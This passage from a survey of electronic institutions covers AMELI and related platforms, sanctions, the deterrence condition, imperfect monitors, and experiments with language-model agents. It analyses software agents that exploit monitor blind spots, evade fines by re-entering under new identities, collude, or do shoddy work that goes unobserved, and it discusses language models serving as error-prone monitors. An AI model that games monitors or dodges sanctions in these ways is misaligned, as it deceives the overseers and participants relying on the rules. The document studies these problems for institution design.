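De Jonge and colleagues place AMELI in the second of four generations of tools and identify several limitations. A single designer has to write the rules before the institution opens, and the rules cannot change while it runs. People can take part through a general-purpose interface, but they have to learn the formal language the software agents use to communicate.

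The third generation kept AMELI and offered it as a service, so that agents already working together in a larger software environment could start an institution when they needed one. De Jonge and colleagues illustrate this with ABC4MAS, a platform for manufacturing. When a customer places an order, an auctioneer agent works out which firms should do which tasks, turns the result into a specification and launches it on AMELI. The auctioneer can then monitor whether the firms are keeping their agreements and whether any task is overdue, and a separate service updates the firms' reputations. The monitoring and reputation updates partly fill a gap in the 2004 design, where nothing happened when an obligation remained unmet.

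In the fourth generation, people design institutions in a web browser, search for specifications that others have written, and take part through pages that the software generates. The editor is simpler but less expressive than ISLANDER. These institutions run on a peer-to-peer network, so they depend less on any one machine.

### Which systems ran on AMELI

Researchers have described many systems as electronic institutions, but fewer used AMELI. The table gives the status of five of these systems as of their published accounts.

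| System | Purpose | What applied the rules | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASFIT | Remote bidding in fish auctions | AMELI | Working, in user tests in 2006 |
| ABC4MAS | Organizing supply chains | AMELI | Case study |
| Hotel information system | Reservations, check-in, accounts | Its own workflow engine | Running in ten hotels in 2006 |
| Carrel | Allocating organs and tissues | Its own manager agents | Proposal |
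| Compranet | Government procurement | A central system without agents | Fully functional by about 2002 |

MASFIT is the closest thing to a commercial test of AMELI. In 2006, its commercial launch still depended on whether AUTEC was satisfied with the business model.

The hotel system was in daily use on a larger scale. Robles, Noriega and colleagues (2006), in *A Hotel Information System implementation using MAS technology*, report that it was running in ten Mexican hotels with 2,040 rooms in total. Its workflow engine follows a script that sets which form a member of staff sees next and when to consult a database or a business rule. Agents handle the forms and the databases. Once two agents are connected, however, the engine only keeps the connection open and does not control the messages they exchange. AMELI was built to control those messages, but the hotel system did not yet include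 it, so the hotels are not evidence that AMELI's checks work in a business. Robles and colleagues regarded the engine's lack of control as a major limitation and planned an extended version with AMELI and governors on top.

Carrel took its notation from ISLANDER. Vázquez-Salceda, Cortés and Padget designed it for hospitals and tissue banks in Spain, with a separate manager agent for each scene, in *Integrating the organ and tissue allocation processes through an Agent-Mediated Electronic Institution*. A hospital's agent first proves its identity with an electronic certificate in a reception room. It may then enter a room where hospitals update their waiting lists or one where the institution assigns organs or tissues. The search for an organ recipient begins when a donor appears, because organs last only hours. Tissues such as corneas and bones keep for days or years, so the institution searches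 for a tissue when a patient needs it. In a final scene, the hospital confirms a provisional assignment, which the institution can still withdraw if a more urgent request arrives.

In the organ scene, much can depend on rules that a check on messages does not cover. To find a recipient for a kidney, the scene's manager applies medical criteria, such as a recipient weight within 20% of the donor's. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues keep these criteria separate from the program because medical practice changes. Some years earlier, doctors had rejected every donor with hepatitis, but the newer rules allow a kidney from a donor with hepatitis B or C to go to a recipient who has had the same disease. If the institution had kept the old rule, it could have turned away usable kidneys even though every message was valid.

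Compranet is based on the same idea of an institution but leaves more to people. Mexican federal agencies are required by law to use it for purchases and contracts. The system enforces deadlines, keeps bids secret until the award and stores copies of all documents for audits and appeals. Noriega notes that its conventions are not explicit enough to rule out differing interpretations, and that participants have considerable freedom at many stages. To get participants to follow the rules, Compranet relies on published information, the opposing interests of buyers and suppliers, and a central authority that settles disputes and can impose penalties.

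## Rules that agents can break: monitoring and sanctions

In AMELI, a message that breaks the rules of a scene has no effect. Compranet's users can break a rule and face a penalty afterwards. Grossi and colleagues use game theory to compare such methods. Regimentation removes a move from the game, while enforcement leaves the move available and changes its payoff.

### When blocking is impossible or unwise

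Software can block only the acts that pass through it, but an act outside an institution may still leave traces inside it. Criado gives the example of black-market sales. The authorities cannot observe these sales directly, but they can detect and punish the money laundering that follows.

Software cannot perfectly enforce some rules by blocking violations, even when every act passes through it. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies "guards", functions that take the history so far and return the permitted next steps. An ideal guard allows exactly the courses of events that comply with the norm and always permits at least one next step. Suppose a norm requires a buyer to pay eventually but sets no deadline. If the guard always lets the buyer wait, the buyer may never pay. If it forbids waiting after the tenth step, it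 rules out payment at the twelfth, which the norm allows. No guard can enforce this norm perfectly, so the designer has to add a deadline, which changes the norm.

Violations of prohibitions are easier to block, but the guard may need to look far ahead. Suppose an agent can start a sequence of three steps in which only the last breaks a norm, and it cannot leave the sequence after the first. A guard that checks one step at a time will allow the first two, and must then either permit the violation or freeze the system. To avoid this, the guard must block the first step, even though that step is harmless in itself. Alechina and colleagues prove that a guard with enough lookahead can enforce any prohibition of this kind perfectly.

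Even when a system can block violations, doing so may be unwise because a rule has exceptions, as with the speeding taxi. Slavkovik and colleagues also describe a robot guide dog whose user orders it forward at a green light. The dog moves back because it detects a car running the red light. A dog that could not disobey would lead its user into the road.

Other violations can be detected only from a pattern of actions, as when buyers at a fish auction collude through bids that are each valid. The software has no single invalid bid to block, so the institution can only penalize the buyers afterwards.

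### Observing, judging, sanctioning and restoring

Suppose a buyer has accepted a box of fish at €18 and must pay within an hour. Enforcement begins when the hour has passed and the monitor has no record of payment. The institution then judges whether the norm applied to this buyer and whether the buyer had a good reason for not paying, such as a fault in the auction house's own payment system. If the norm applied and there was no such reason, the institution fines the buyer. It can also repair the damage, for example by reselling the fish and charging the buyer for any loss.

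In *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, Lopes Cardoso (2010) distinguishes penalties that discourage future violations ("deterrence") from those that compensate the injured party ("retribution"). Under one contract in the thesis, a seller who takes payment but doesn't deliver must refund the price plus an extra sum. The seller could default on that obligation too, so the contract may still need a penalty that the institution can collect.

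The proposal by Slavkovik and colleagues concentrates on how an institution judges violations. The institution opens a case for every observed event and works out which norms applied and whether the agent broke any. If the agent offers a justification that fits the evidence, the institution can waive the penalty, but it keeps the breach on record. For other breaches, the response depends on the agent's intent. An agent that broke a rule unintentionally gets a milder response. One that broke it for gain is sanctioned, and its case may lead to better monitoring. An agent that openly protests against a bad rule is also sanctioned, but the institution records the protest for whoever reviews the rules. Provocateurs are punished too, but the institution gives them no such way to reach the reviewers. The design is conceptual and untested, and it assumes that the institution judges correctly, so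 agents cannot appeal.

### How large a sanction must be

Let *g* be an agent's gain from a violation, *p* the probability that the monitor detects it, and *s* the sanction. On average, the violation earns the agent *g* − *ps*. It does not pay if

`p × s ≥ g`

This is the deterrence condition. When the two sides are equal the agent is indifferent, so a careful designer sets the sanction slightly higher.

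In the four-agent game, an agent that keeps its unit gains 0.5 whatever the others do. The fine therefore has to exceed these amounts:

| Probability of detection | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 10% | 5 |

The fine of 0.6 from the first section deters free-riding if detection is certain. At 25% detection, the average fine for free-riding is only 0.15, so agents still gain by free-riding.

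The condition assumes that agents care only about their average payoff and can pay the fine. In the four-agent game, they often cannot pay it. A free-rider ends the round with its own unit plus its share of the fund, so it has 1 if nobody else contributed and 2 if two others did. Unless it has other money, it can pay a fine above 2 only if all three others contributed. If the institution can collect at most 1, it has to detect more than half of all violations.

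Late detection raises the required sanction. Suppose the violation shows only in a pattern, and an audit after ten rounds is certain to find it. By then the free-rider has gained 5, so a single sanction has to be at least 5. If the audit succeeds only half the time, the sanction has to be at least 10. In general, after *n* rounds the condition becomes

`p × s ≥ n × g`

Alternatively, the institution can keep complete records and impose a separate fine for each past round. Ten fines of 0.6 add up to 6, which is enough if the audit is certain to succeed.

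The table already accounts for a simpler kind of delay. If the monitor has a 25% chance of catching a free-rider in each round, catching one takes four rounds on average. By then the free-rider has gained 2, which equals the fine in the table.

Economists have also proposed basing sanctions on the harm done. As Lopes Cardoso summarizes the theory, a sanction equal to the harm gives agents the right incentives if detection is certain and they are neutral towards risk. If they dislike risk, the best sanction tends to be lower. A free-rider in the four-agent game gains 0.5 but reduces the payoff of each of the other three by 0.5, so the fine would be 1.5. This deters ordinary free-riding, but an agent with an urgent use for its unit can keep it and pay the fine if that use is worth more to it than the fine. The agent then gains more than the others lose, so a fine can allow for an exception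 the designer didn't foresee.

### Rules that update what each agent owes

García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, add a layer to electronic institutions that keeps a list of every agent's obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Rules update the list as events occur. In their example, a buyer with 3,000 in credit accepts an offer of a car for 1,200. A rule matches the offer with the acceptance and adds an obligation to pay. The buyer is also prohibited from asking to leave the payment scene.

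The system records attempted messages separately from accepted ones, so a rule can penalize an attempt. One of the sample rules does this (in simplified notation):

```
attempted(A, message) ∧ prohibited(A, message) ∧ credit(A, C)
→ replace credit(A, C) with credit(A, C − C/10)
  delete the attempt
```

A buyer with a credit of 3,000 loses 10% of it, or 300, if it asks to leave. A second request costs 10% of the remaining 2,700, or 270. The rule also deletes the request, so it combines a fine with regimentation. To make the prohibition breakable, the designer would have the rule accept the message and then charge for it. The designer would then need to set the fine carefully, because 10% of an agent's credit doesn't depend on how much the agent gains from a violation, and an agent with almost no credit would lose almost nothing.

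García-Camino and colleagues' system keeps all of this information in one shared store, so a rule can use messages from any number of agents. The buyer's payment can directly create the seller's obligation to deliver, without the extra notification that AMELI needs. The drawback is that governors must stop adding messages while a central agent updates the store.

The Barcelona group's tools later gained a similar option. *Modeling Agent Institutions*, by Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, describes an inference engine that checks each message against a list of norms before the scene rules apply. If the message violates a norm, the engine takes the corrective action the designer specified.

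### ANTE's adaptive fines

ANTE, a framework for electronic contracts developed at the University of Porto, adjusts its fines to the agents' behavior. Lopes Cardoso tested the method in simulations with 10,000 agents and 1,000 rounds. Each obligation in a contract had its own fine, which started at zero. After every round, the software raised the fine by 0.1 if violations of that obligation exceeded a limit, and otherwise lowered it by 0.01. The limit depended on how many agents had faced the decision whether to meet the obligation. By the formula in Lopes Cardoso's thesis, it was about 25 violations for 100 agents and just under 1,000 for all 10,000.

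The agents differed in their tolerance for risk and their concern for others. Cautious agents refused contracts with high fines, and selfish ones broke any obligation if they gained by doing so. In a population with an even mix of both traits, the fines rose until violations fell to the tolerated level, then stayed roughly constant.

The method failed when most agents were both cautious and selfish. Each obligation cost 10 to fulfil. Under the simulation's formulas, a typical agent in this population would refuse any contract with a fine above about 1.1, but would fulfil the last obligation in a contract only if the fine for breaking it was at least 8.9. No fine could make such an agent both sign the contract and fulfil that obligation. Few agents signed contracts, and those that did broke them. The deterrence condition covers only the decision to fulfil a contract, not the decision to sign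 it, so a designer who relies on it alone may see no violations only because agents have stopped signing contracts.

These simulations assumed that the institution detects every violation and can always collect the fine, so they do not show how the method performs with a weak monitor. In practice, ANTE depends on reports because its agents can deal with each other unobserved, whereas AMELI carries all its agents' messages. According to Fornara and colleagues, trusted third parties inform ANTE about the movement of money, products and information under each contract. For example, a bank might confirm a payment. ANTE also passes the results to a service that rates each agent's trustworthiness, so an agent that violates a rule can lose future business as well as being fined.

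### Power and permission in OCeAN/MANET

OCeAN is a model for specifying institutions, and MANET places them in a software environment of nested spaces. Both distinguish the power to do something from the permission to do it. Fornara and colleagues explain that an act is void if the agent lacks the power to perform it. If the agent has the power but lacks permission, the act takes effect and counts as a violation.

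In an auction, for example, a bidder's announcement that the sale is over has no effect. If an auctioneer closes the sale before the permitted time, the sale still ends, but the auctioneer can be sanctioned. AMELI's scene rules don't make this distinction. In OCeAN, designers can choose for each rule whether breaking it is impossible or punishable.

Nesting also lets a norm in one space apply to the spaces inside it. A marketplace in MANET may contain many auctions, each with its own rules, and a marketplace norm can prohibit agents in a certain role from bidding in any of them. This works only if the designer makes bids observable outside their own auction. The developers used MANET to run a simulated energy market.

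### Artifacts in MOISE+ and JaCaMo

MOISE+, a model by Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, describes an organization through its roles, its shared goals and the norms that connect them. The programming platform JaCaMo combines a version of this model with Jason, a language for writing agents, and with artifacts, which are shared software objects that agents can observe and operate.

One type of artifact tracks a shared plan. Suppose three agents have to build a house, and one has committed to laying the floor once the foundations are ready. When another agent reports that the foundations are finished, the artifact issues an obligation to lay the floor by a certain date. If the date passes without a report that the floor is done, the artifact signals a violation. Agents responsible for enforcement can then investigate why and decide on a sanction. The artifacts also make some violations impossible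 (regimentation), such as taking a role that already has its maximum number of agents.

Agents in AMELI send their ordinary messages through governors, but the builders can talk to one another directly and use the artifacts only for organizational acts, such as taking a role or reporting a finished goal. Unless someone checks, a builder could therefore report a floor as finished without having laid it.

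### What a monitor cannot detect

Sanctions work only if the monitor can distinguish a violation from permitted behavior. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives the example of a road with a limit of 60 miles per hour, where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. A camera on the road can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it gives the same reading for a legal car at 60 and a speeding car at 70.

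They define a monitor by the yes-or-no conditions it can check in each state of the system. Two histories are indistinguishable if these checks give the same results at every step. The monitor can report a violation with certainty only if every history that fits its readings breaks the norm, and can report compliance only if none of them does. Otherwise the result is undefined, as it is for the cars at 60 and 70. A monitor is perfect for a given norm if it never returns "undefined", so the same camera would be perfect for a limit of 70.

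This suggests changing the norm to fit the monitor. Alechina and colleagues give a method for finding the weaker norm that lets the monitor catch as many violations of the original as possible without ever accusing a compliant agent. In the road example, the weaker norm prohibits only 80. The computation needed to find it may grow exponentially with the number of questions and conditions, and they show that the problem itself is hard.

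The weaker norm is also the one that self-interested agents will follow. A driver who knows how the camera works can drive at 70 without risking a fine. The probability of detection at that speed is zero, so the deterrence condition fails however large the fine is.

A designer who wants to keep the original norm can add monitors. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout studied in 2013 how to combine several imperfect monitors into one that can check a norm fully. A second camera that distinguishes 60 from 70 would be enough here. Monitors cost money, so *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, by Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, examines where to put them on a limited budget, given the cost of each monitor, the part of the system it covers and the norms that need checking.

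### False accusations

A monitor may also report violations that never happened. Let *q* be the probability that it accuses an agent that complied. Compliance now costs *qs* on average, so the deterrence condition becomes

`(p − q) × s ≥ g`

Suppose the monitor in the four-agent game detects 25% of free-riders and wrongly accuses 5% of contributors. The minimum fine that deters free-riding then rises from 2 to 2.5. At that fine, each contributor loses an average of 0.125 a round to mistaken fines, an eighth of its net gain when everyone contributes. If the monitor accuses contributors as often as free-riders, no fine deters free-riding, because agents are equally likely to be fined whether or not they contribute.

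A larger fine is therefore a poor substitute for a better monitor, because it can restore deterrence but also increases the loss from each mistaken fine. This problem also matters when language models act as monitors, a use that Slavkovik and colleagues mention as a recent line of research. A language model could apply a standard like "bargain in good faith", which the older notations cannot express, but it could also miss violations or flag agents that complied. The designer would need to measure both error rates before setting a fine.

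### Agents that leave and return

A software agent can sometimes avoid a sanction by leaving the institution and returning under a new name. If a new identity is free, the agent loses nothing from an unpaid fine or a bad record. More generally, an agent can't lose more from a sanction than it would from abandoning its identity, including any money or business it would leave behind.

One response is to require a deposit. Lopes Cardoso's simulations assume that agents pay in money on entry and that the institution controls it, so agents cannot escape ANTE's fines. In the four-agent game with 25% detection, the deposit would have to be more than 2 units. Each agent starts with only 1, so this rule would exclude any agent without other funds. Lopes Cardoso also notes that higher fines require larger financial guarantees, which some agents cannot provide. With a deposit of 1, every agent could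 enter, but the institution would have to detect more than half of all violations.

An institution can also make identities persistent. Fornara and colleagues list identity certificates and bonds among the devices an institution needs in addition to its norms. In the Barcelona model, an agent active in several scenes at once has a single credit account, so it cannot escape a debt by moving to another auction. Its owner could still register a second agent, unless certificates identify the owner and the issuer refuses duplicates. Carrel's hospitals could easily meet this requirement, but an open market might lose participants who want to remain anonymous.

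Graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with each violation, limit the damage from false accusations. Suppose an agent gets a warning for the first violation, a fine for the second and expulsion for the third. If the monitor wrongly accuses a contributor in 5% of rounds and its errors are independent, the chance that the contributor is expelled after three rounds is 1 in 8,000. But agents that change names can exploit a mild first step. A free-rider that returns as a newcomer after each warning gains 0.5 every time and never reaches the fine. A deposit does not prevent this if the agent gets it back on leaving. A non-refundable entry fee above 0.5 would, although honest newcomers would have to pay it too. If certificates identify the owner, the institution can instead carry the warning over to the owner's next agent.

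## How an agent takes norms into its decisions

Sanctions influence only agents that take them into account. The deterrence condition assumes that agents do, but programmers can build agents that don't. An agent might obey every rule it knows regardless of sanctions, or fail to notice that a rule applies to it.

### From a rule to an action

Most research on this question uses belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent stores beliefs about its surroundings, desires, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. According to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024), to handle norms the agent must recognize new ones, work out which of its actions they affect, reason about them, and decide whether to comply. If agents also enforce norms on one another, each must be able to detect a violation, choose a sanction and apply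 it.

Consider again the buyer who has an hour to pay €18 for a box of fish. In AMELI the first step is easy, because the governor tells the buyer about the obligation. The buyer must then compare the obligation with its other plans. If it has only €18 and wants to spend it on another box, the norm conflicts with a goal. If it also owes the port a €10 fee by the same deadline, two norms conflict because it cannot pay both. If the buyer defaults and is fined, or sees another buyer fined, it can raise its estimate of the chance of detection.

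Yan and colleagues also propose a language, NPL(s), in which designers write sanctions separately from norms. In their example, an agent, Alice, has three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline and has no emergency, a rule creates a fine, which another agent, Bob, is obliged to apply within two seconds. If Bob fails, another rule calls for his removal from the system.

### Filters, costs and reasons

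The simplest way to build a norm into an agent is as a filter. NoA, one of the first normative architectures, excludes any action that would break a norm the agent has adopted. This is regimentation inside the agent, since the filter removes forbidden actions before the agent compares its options. A later version of NoA only labels such actions and lets the agent decide whether to take them.

Other architectures count a violation against an option. Nu-BDI scores an agent's plans and picks the one that violates the norms least. Fagundes and colleagues built self-interested agents that compare the expected utility of complying and violating, given the penalty and the chance of detection. The deterrence condition describes these self-interested agents.

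An agent can also treat a norm as a reason in itself, even when nobody is watching. BOID adds obligations to an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and settles conflicts between them by a fixed order of priority. A selfish BOID agent puts its desires first, and a socially responsible one puts its obligations first. EMIL-A agents also track how prominent each norm is in their group and sanction other agents.

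The three designs can act differently when the driverless taxi has a passenger in a medical emergency. Suppose the taxi can keep to the speed limit, speed on the main road, or speed through side streets past a school. Speeding saves the same few minutes on either route. The main road has a camera that catches every speeding car, and the fine is €100. The side streets have no camera. The software values the time saved at €150 in an emergency and €10 on an ordinary trip.

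| Action | Net value in an emergency | Net value on an ordinary trip |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Speed on the main road | 50 | −90 |
| Speed past the school | 150 | 10 |

A taxi with a filter keeps to the limit on both trips, whatever happens to the passenger. A taxi that counts only the expected fine will speed past the school on both trips. In the third design, suppose the programmer ranks the safety of the schoolchildren first, then the patient, then the general speed limit, and convenience last. This taxi speeds on the main road in the emergency and incurs the fine, but keeps to the limit on ordinary trips.

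The last taxi does best here only because its programmer chose a sensible ranking. If obligations always come first, the agent acts just like one with a filter, which is why Yan and colleagues describe socially responsible BOID agents as regimenting norms. A filter needs norms that are consistent and allow for exceptions. In the earlier settlement scene, paying first and delivering first both break a rule, so a strict filter leaves no way to complete the sale. Nu-BDI would pick the least bad option. For agents that count costs, compliance depends on the monitor. With the same fine, a camera outside the school would stop a cost-counting taxi from speeding there on ordinary trips.

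### Learning a norm from who gets punished

An agent can also acquire norms through training. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, software classifies a robot's behavior as fulfilling a norm, violating it or neither, and turns the result into rewards. This method still needs someone to write the norm. An agent may be able to infer an unwritten norm by watching which actions other agents punish.

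*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn a group's norms by observing when its members punish each other. Each agent's goals and decision rules are private, but every agent can observe every sanction and what the punisher saw just before it. If an agent could have punished another and did not, that counts as approval. Each agent uses these examples to train a small neural network that classifies whether the group would punish a given behavior.

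The agents also have a built-in motive to punish what the group punishes. An agent gets a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and loses twice that amount for punishing when the classifier doesn't. Agents get no bonus for obeying the norm, but they learn to obey it because being punished reduces their reward.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested groups of these agents in two simulated games:

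- **Allelopathic Harvest.** Sixteen agents eat berries of three colors. Each color grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting a single color. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. All would rather eat than plant.
- **Clean Up with Startup Problem.** Apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. Cleaning takes time that an agent could spend eating.

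In both games, an agent's color shows what work it did last, and gray usually marks a free-rider. Agents punish by firing a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 of its points and removes it for 25 steps.

The comparison groups used the same learning algorithm, A3C, without the classifier or the extra motive. Over 20 runs of the harvest game and 10 of the cleaning game, the groups with the classifier earned more on average, even after subtracting the reward they lost to punishment. In the harvest game, the leading color rose to more than half of the berries on average. The number of hits stayed about the same in the harvest game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how agents used punishment rather than from less punishment.

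But some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If the agents happen to plant blue early and punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved, and the habit then sustains itself. These agents follow their norm, but they would all be better off planting red or green.

In further runs of the cleaning game, agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed still did better than the comparison group, but not as well as agents with access to every sanction. When the classifier kept learning throughout the run, instead of stopping at a set point, earnings rose early and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why. One possible explanation is that once agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no new examples of it being punished and eventually stops classifying it as forbidden.

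The classifier also relies on a visible cue, here the agents' colors, so it would not easily pick up a norm against, say, secret agreements between buyers. The main comparison was between groups where every agent had the motive to punish and groups where none did. It therefore does not show how an agent with that motive would fare among agents that leave punishment to others.

### Several chiefs, one authority

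A newcomer may also find several institutions that claim to set the rules. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues, 2024) treats an institution as authoritative if the group punishes according to its announcements. The experiment placed an agent built on the language model GPT-4 in a farming village with five crops. One or more chieftains announced which crop to harvest, and the other villagers, who followed fixed programs, criticized anyone who picked the wrong one. The agent's only instruction was to "be a good citizen".

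With the normative module, the newcomer asks the language model whether the villagers would criticize each action it is considering, and whether each chieftain would. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose judgments match the villagers'. Suppose one chieftain says to pick apples and another says to pick plums. Both start with a weight of 1, and each mismatch halves a chieftain's weight. If the villagers criticize plum-picking three times, the plum chieftain's weight falls to 1/8.

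In one test, a single chieftain called for apples, but the villagers ignored the call and criticized anyone who obeyed. With only one villager, the agent with the module still picked apples, more often when there were more crops to choose from. With five villagers, it almost stopped. An agent without the module kept picking a high proportion of apples. In another test, there were several chieftains, and the villagers all followed the one who called for apples. The agent with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the agent without it often failed to settle on them, especially when there were few villagers to criticize it.

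Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. They also told the agents that the village does better if everyone harvests the same crop, but did not model this benefit. The experiment therefore measures whether a newcomer conforms to the group, but provides little evidence about whether the group benefits.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell develop the idea further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, though they report no experiments. They distinguish normative competence, the ability to predict and avoid sanctions, from normative compliance, which means keeping the rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished. They would measure compliance by counting an agent's punishable acts, whether or not anyone punished them. By this standard, the taxi speeding past the school is competent but not compliant.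 They also propose public institutions that agents could consult about unclear cases while working.

In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognize and apply norms in everyday tasks such as tidying and serving. Even the strongest models they tested were inconsistent, particularly when norms were unstated, vague or conflicting. A module that uses a language model to predict criticism could make the same mistakes.

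### Can designers rely on an agent's values?

Designers disagree about whether an institution should rely on agents having internalized its norms or assume that they are purely self-interested. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that rules alone cannot produce the best outcome if they fail to distinguish situations that call for different actions. The same problem arises when the rules cannot distinguish good work from bad.

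The four-agent game can show this if each agent can make either a good contribution, which costs it 1 and adds 2 to the fund, or a shoddy one, which costs 0.6 and adds 1. The institution can tell whether an agent contributed but not how well, and it fines those that contribute nothing. An agent that switches from good to shoddy saves 0.4 and loses only 0.25 from its share of the fund. All four therefore make shoddy contributions, which a monitor would not detect as violations, and net 0.4 each instead of the 1 they would net from good ones.

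Huang and colleagues define a prosocial agent as one that maximizes its own payoff plus λ times the group's total payoff. In this game, switching from a shoddy contribution to a good one lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.15 and raises the group's total by 0.6. The agent makes the good contribution if 0.6λ is greater than 0.15, or λ is above 0.25. A designer who knew the payoffs could calculate how much concern for others the agents need to make good contributions.

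The general theorem assumes that, under any rules the designer can write, there are some situations where the best outcome is not stable among self-interested agents. It follows almost directly that such agents sometimes miss the best outcome, so the theorem is less surprising than it sounds. Its practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues accept that it fails if the institution can attach large enough payments to the right result. In the example, an institution that could see the fund's total might fine all four agents 1 whenever the total fell below 8. No agent would then gain by being the only one to do shoddy work, although if one did so anyway, the three careful agents would be fined too.

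The experiments used five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In one game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make, which could not be observed under any contract. The table shows the average efficiency, where 100 is the best result for the group.

| Contract | Told to maximize own payoff | No such instruction | Told to maximize group payoff |
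|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Agreed but not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100 |
| Enforced by software | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

The selfish models kept the enforced contract and cooperated about 82% of the time, but they often made little effort, so efficiency stayed near 40. When the game did not involve effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial models under an enforced contract shrank from 60 points to 16, which was not statistically significant.

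The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model told to maximize the group's payoff will cooperate if it follows instructions. That does not show that a value would survive training or pressure to earn more. The middle column is more informative. Without a contract, most of the uninstructed models played as if they cared only about themselves, but an agreement that nobody enforced raised average efficiency from 9.2 to 88.7. Either the models have some disposition to keep agreements, or they just learned what to do from the negotiation. The effect nearly disappeared when the models were prompted to be selfish.

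Pierucci and colleagues had argued the opposite a few months earlier. Human institutions can draw on guilt, moral commitment and concern for reputation, but AI systems may have no reliable equivalent. A prompt can forbid collusion, but it attaches no consequence to breaking the rule. They therefore propose sanctions that depend only on agents' observable behavior. Enforcing them requires no knowledge of an agent's internals, so the same rules can govern a simple program and a language model.

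That is true of detecting a violation, but less so of setting the penalty. Pierucci and colleagues' proof requires the sanction to exceed the most any agent could gain by deviating, and that gain depends on what the agent wants. An operator who assumes that a buyer cares only about profit may set a fine too low to deter one whose goal is to drive a rival out of the market. The institution also cannot sanction the shoddy work in the example, because it does not observe that work.

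Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, adds that an open system cannot assume every participant has received the same moral instruction, or that such an instruction will survive competition. GPT-4o was the only model that sometimes cooperated without any supporting mechanism, and it died out in a simulation where strategies that earned more became more common. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that training an agent to treat the world as fixed is unlikely to produce a cooperative one, because deploying the agent changes how everyone else behaves.

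Concern for others can also do harm if it extends only to the other players, since it would help two competing firms keep their prices high.

Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a single selfish agent can exploit the rest or even cause cooperation to collapse. They suggest that agents might inspect one another's code before agreeing to work together, but most open systems do not allow this. In the game with hidden quality, one selfish agent among three prosocial ones nets 1.15, while the others net 0.75 each. The prosocial agents still do better than the 0.4 they would get if everyone's work were shoddy, but owners who copy the highest-earning agent will copy the selfish one.

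## Reciprocity, reputation and punishment without a designed institution

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread when agents, or their owners, copy whoever gets the highest payoff. Biologists developed it for animals, where a trait spreads if its carriers leave more offspring, but the same mathematics describes imitation among people, firms or programs. *Modelling enduring institutions* (Powers, Ekárt and Lewis, 2018) gives the example of firms, which are more likely to copy a financially successful rival than a bankrupt one. Cooperation survives in such a model only if it brings a higher payoff than the alternatives. The agents don't have to understand the game, and nobody sets rules for them.

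### How copying changes a population

Suppose a share *xᵢ* of a very large population uses strategy *i* and earns *fᵢ* on average. From time to time, each agent compares itself with another agent chosen at random. If the other earns more, the agent switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Users of *i* and *j* meet at a rate proportional to *xᵢxⱼ*, so the net flow from *j* to *i* is *xᵢxⱼ*(*fᵢ* − *fⱼ*). Adding up the flows from all the other strategies gives the replicator equation, where *f̄* is the average payoff in the population:

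`dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)`

A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and becomes less common if it earns less. In the biological version, *f* measures offspring instead of earnings.

The simplest test is a game for two agents, in which each can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. Let *b* be 3 and *c* be 1. Two helpers net 2 each and two defectors net 0. If a helper meets a defector, the helper loses 1 and the defector gains 3. When a share *x* of the population helps, helpers earn 3*x* − 1 on average and defectors earn 3*x*. Defectors are always ahead by 1, so the equation becomes

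`dx/dt = −x(1 − x)`

Helpers therefore decline from any starting share below 100%, and the average payoff, 2*x*, falls with them.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few agents using an alternative cannot displace it once nearly everyone follows it. Writing *E(S, T)* for the payoff of strategy *S* against strategy *T*, the condition is that for every alternative *T*, either

`E(S, S) > E(T, S)`

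or

`E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)`

Under the first line, newcomers do worse against the majority than the majority does against itself, and the second deals with ties. Unconditional helping fails because a defector among helpers earns 3 while the helpers earn 2. Unconditional defection passes because a lone helper among defectors earns −1 while the defectors earn 0.

### Meeting the same agent again

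The result changes if the same two agents may meet again. Suppose that after each round they play another with probability *w*, so they play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. An agent playing tit-for-tat helps in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Two such agents help each other throughout and earn (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) each. A constant defector paired with one of them gains *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore keeps out constant defection if

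`(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b`

Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) states that direct reciprocity can support cooperation only if the chance of meeting again exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, that chance must exceed one third.

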